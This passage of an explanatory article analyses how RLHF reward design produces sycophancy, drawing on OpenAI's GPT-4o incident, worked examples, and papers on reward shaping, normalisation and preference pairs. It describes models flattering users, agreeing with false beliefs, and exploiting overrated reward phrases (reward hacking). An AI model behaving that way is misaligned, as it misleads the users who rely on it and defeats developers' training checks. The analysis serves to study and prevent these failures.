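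OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good before the release, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users in the trial seemed to like it.

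Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let personality problems block a release, and give hands-on testing more influence. It also planned an optional early trial for volunteers. Most of these changes would help OpenAI catch a bad model. Only a few concern the reward itself, such as giving long-term user satisfaction much more weight.

### How three harmless changes can add up

An example with invented numbers shows how changes that pass when tested separately could fail when combined. Suppose a user wants to spend their savings on a café that opens only on Sundays. A candid reply points out the problem, and a flattering one praises the idea. The reference model writes each half the time, and the primary reward scores the candid reply 1 point higher. Each of three proposed training changes happens to raise the flattering reply's score by 0.4. With the KL coefficient $\beta$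 at 0.1, the optimal policies are as follows.

| Changes included | Candid reply's lead | Flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.005% |
| One | 0.6 | 0.2% |
| Two | 0.2 | 12% |
| All three | −0.2 | 88% |

A developer who tested each change separately would see about one flattering reply in 400 in each test. The rewards add linearly, but the policy depends on the exponential of their sum, so most of the change in behaviour happens as the total crosses zero. A stronger KL penalty makes the shift more gradual. At $\beta = 1$, the same three changes together raise the share of flattering replies from 27% to 55%.

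A developer also can't tell much about a term's influence from its weight without knowing how widely its scores vary. Suppose the thumbs signal has a weight of 5% and the primary reward has 95%, but the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 20 points higher while the primary reward scores it 1 point lower. The flattering reply then wins, because it gains 1 point from user feedback and loses only 0.95 from the primary reward. A developer could fix this by rescaling the scores, but would first have to notice that the two terms disagreed about flattery.

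A new term doesn't have to measure flattery to increase it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimising a reward makes a model agree more often with false beliefs. Let $p$ be the share of the reference model's replies that agree with the user's mistake. If optimisation is weak, meaning that $\beta$ is large, the change in that share is approximately

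$$\Delta p \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big),$$

where the bars are the average rewards of replies that agree with the mistake and replies that correct it. When a developer adds rewards together, their average gaps add too. A term for warmth or user satisfaction therefore increases sycophancy if agreeing replies happen to score higher on it by more than they lose on all the other terms.

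The factor $p(1-p)$ means that the same reward can have different effects on different models. With an average gap of 0.2 and $\beta = 1$, training increases the rate of agreeing with the mistake by 5 percentage points for a model that already agrees half the time, but by only 0.2 points for one that agrees 1% of the time. An unchanged reward that was safe for last year's model may therefore not be safe for the next one.

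### Rewards that the policy can exploit

Average reward gaps aren't enough to predict what happens under stronger optimisation. Suppose all candid replies have a reward of 0.5. Nine in ten flattering replies have a reward of 0, but the tenth has a reward of 3 because it contains a phrase the reward model overrates. Flattering replies have a lower average reward, 0.3, so training with a large $\beta$ makes them slightly rarer. With a smaller $\beta$, the policy shifts towards the overrated phrase.

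Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a defence called Preference as Reward (PAR). It replaces the raw score $r$ with

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reply from the reference model. This is the probability of beating a reference reply that Wang and colleagues used, but without the logarithm. It rises quickly around the reference level and stays between 0 and 1, whereas the logarithm has no lower limit.

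The table shows the share of flattering replies in the example when the reference score is 0 and the reference model flatters half the time.

| Reward | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 49.6% | 64% | 94% | 100% |
| PAR | 49.8% | 48% | 47% | 75% |

PAR keeps the overrated phrase from dominating under moderate optimisation, but the phrase still has the highest reward, so the policy eventually moves towards it.

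Fu and colleagues found something similar when they trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO on a general preference dataset. With raw scores, the reward kept rising while the replies got worse. One reply to a request for slides about computer chips in aerospace was impressive-sounding nonsense about "cosmic threads". After one pass through the data, this policy's win rate against the starting model was only 0.1%, as scored by a judge model and corrected for length. The win rate was 70.8% with PAR and 47.6% with the logarithmic version.

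The failure with raw scores was partly due to a weak KL penalty. The main comparison used a coefficient of 0.005, and in a separate test, raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the replies. Fu and colleagues say that PAR has little effect on how good a model is at its best. It mainly gives developers more time to stop training before the replies deteriorate. PAR's advantage was smaller with GRPO, which compares replies within a group, and on one model the raw score did slightly better.

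Bounding rewards could have limited how much a thumbs signal contributed to GPT-4o's total reward, but it could also weaken a term that restrains sycophancy. If a candid reply scores 4 points above the reference and a flattering one scores 3 points above it, PAR reduces the gap between them from 1 to 0.03. An extra reward of 0.05 for flattery would then reverse their order. Developers still need to check how the terms combine, even if each one is bounded.

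### Adding rewards before or after normalising them

GRPO's normalisation causes another complication when a reward has several parts, because developers usually add the parts together before normalising. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a January paper from NVIDIA, points out that replies satisfying different goals can then receive the same training signal.

Suppose there are four possible replies to a user who has stated a false belief. Two correct the mistake coldly, one agrees with it warmly, and one agrees with it coldly. One reward gives a point for correcting the mistake, and another gives a point for warmth.

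| Reply | Correction | Warmth | Add, then normalise | Normalise, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold correction (two replies) | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Warm agreement | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Cold agreement | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

If the rewards are added first, training encourages correction and flattery equally. GDPO instead normalises each reward separately, adds the results and then rescales them across the whole training batch, so correction and flattery get different values. The table omits the rescaling because it doesn't change the order. GDPO also gives a stronger signal when one reply satisfies both goals and another satisfies neither than when they differ on only one goal. With only two replies, ordinary GRPO treats these cases the same.

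In this example, though, GDPO favours the flattering reply because warmth is rarer in the group than correction. It would favour correction if that were rarer, as in a group with one correction and two warm agreements. The equal values also may not have been an error. The developer gave correction and warmth one point each, so the sum correctly treats them as equally good. A developer who thinks correction matters more has to give it more weight in the reward.

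Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tasks with answers that are easy to check. In one, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Before this training, the model got 29.8% of problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, right but almost always exceeded the limit. With GDPO it got 29.4% right and exceeded the limit 6.5% of the time, and with GRPO it got 23.1% right and exceeded it 10.8% of the time. Both methods made the answers shorter, but GDPO reduced accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, while GRPO reduced it by almost seven.

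Liu and colleagues' experiments with weights are more relevant to the GPT-4o update. In a larger model, they reduced the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, but the share of overlong answers hardly changed. Keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right, so the model learned to do it even for a smaller reward. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They got more predictable results by giving the length reward only when the answer was correct. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

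Flattery is probably also easier to learn than good judgement, so giving less weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have done less than OpenAI expected. A reward that counts user approval only when a reply is accurate might work better. It would resemble GPT-5's reward, which multiplies helpfulness by safety, but it would need a reliable check for accuracy, which is much harder to build for relationship advice than for a mathematics problem.

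### Steering several rewards after training

A developer can also train one model to follow different reward weights and choose between them later. Karouzos and Aletras (2026) do this in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* by training a small set of extra network weights, called an adapter, for each objective. During training, a setting such as 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness determines both how the model mixes its adapters and how much each reward counts.

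The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Moving the setting from one end to the other changed the average helpfulness score by up to 1.93 and the harmlessness score by up to 1.98. When they varied only the reward weights during training and kept the adapter mixture fixed, the ranges shrank to 0.14 and 0.17. This restricted version never learned to connect different mixtures with different goals, so changing the mixture later had little effect. The smaller ranges therefore don't show that reward weights have little effect on a model trained for a single purpose.

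The control was still imperfect. In one example, a user asked about manipulative marketing techniques. As the researchers moved the setting from harmlessness towards helpfulness, the harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8, then rose to 7.8. Average scores changed more regularly, but a developer can't rely on the setting alone to get a particular tone in a particular situation.

Karouzos and Aletras also tested normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does. This improved the range of trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness on all four models they tried. It helped two of four models on mathematics problems with extra instructions, but neither of the two models they tested on rewriting comments to hide personal details. They think normalisation gives too much influence to rewards that vary little within a group, the same effect that favoured warm agreement in the four-reply example.

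### Removing a bad term

Separate reward terms let developers look for the one responsible for a problem. OpenAI had more success with this in a later case, when its models began to mention goblins and gremlins far too often after the release of GPT-5.1. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

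Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* explains that OpenAI compared training replies that mentioned goblins and similar creatures with replies that didn't, and found that one reward signal scored the creature replies higher. The signal was meant only to encourage a playful style, but creature metaphors were apparently a reliable way to get a high score.

By then the habit had spread to replies outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. This shows that a style can outlast the setting in which a developer rewarded it, but not that the fix failed, because the fix came too late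 for GPT-5.5. A developer can delete a reward term quickly, but has to retrain the model to remove what it learned, and may have to clean the data as well.

### Would preference pairs have prevented it?

If OpenAI had trained GPT-4o with DPO on a single set of preference pairs, it would have had no reward terms to weight against each other, no separate scores to normalise and no reward model for the policy to exploit. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, DPO often matched or beat reinforcement learning. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, DPO's final win rate was about 74%, compared with 62% for GRPO with PAR and 52% for GRPO with the raw score.

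But preference pairs can contain the same preference for agreement. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people are more likely to prefer replies that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. DPO would learn this preference as accurately as a reward model would, because DPO and training with a reward model have the same optimum.

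OpenAI's own trial suggested that users liked the new model. OpenAI's measures for such trials include users' choices between two replies shown side by side, but the company didn't publish those results separately. Still, if those users had supplied the training pairs, the pairs would probably have favoured the sycophantic replies too.

Shapira and colleagues find that, as with refusals, only mixed pairs matter, in this case pairs where one reply agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing reply is positive. Agreement can be the majority choice in most pairs without meeting this condition. Suppose raters choose agreement 55% of the time in nine mixed pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, where the mistake is dangerous. The log-odds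 are 0.2 in each of the first nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth, so the average is about −0.3 and the reward favours correction.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a hint from the user that pointed to a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with the reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When they then sampled several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score, the model became more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others. Raters may find it even harder to resist agreement on personal matters than on factual questions with known answers.

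Shapira and colleagues suspect that raters who write their own prompts favour agreement more, because they may share any mistake in the prompt. They haven't tested this, but a thumbs-up in ChatGPT is an extreme case, since the person who clicks it always wrote the prompt. Preference pairs from independent raters might therefore have been safer than users' thumbs ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that a change in the rater's own state could also cause bias.

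A developer with a biased reward can also add a term to correct it. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from every reply that agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common:

$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \beta\log\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{agree}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{correct}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}\right),$$

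where the averages run over the reference model's agreeing and correcting replies. If the flattering replies in the overrated-phrase example all agree with a false belief and the candid ones correct it, the penalty is 0.57 at $\beta = 1$ and 1.36 at $\beta = 0.5$. Either brings the share of flattering replies back to 50%. A penalty that is large enough for one training run can thus be too small for a more strongly optimised one.

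The penalty only stops sycophancy from growing, so a reference model that already flatters half the time will continue to do so. The penalty also requires a grader that can detect when a user is wrong and when a reply endorses the mistake. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with it, and they warn that a policy could learn to exploit such a grader's errors. Grading GPT-4o's replies this way would have been especially hard, because much of what the model did wrong, such as fuelling a user's anger, didn't involve a false statement.
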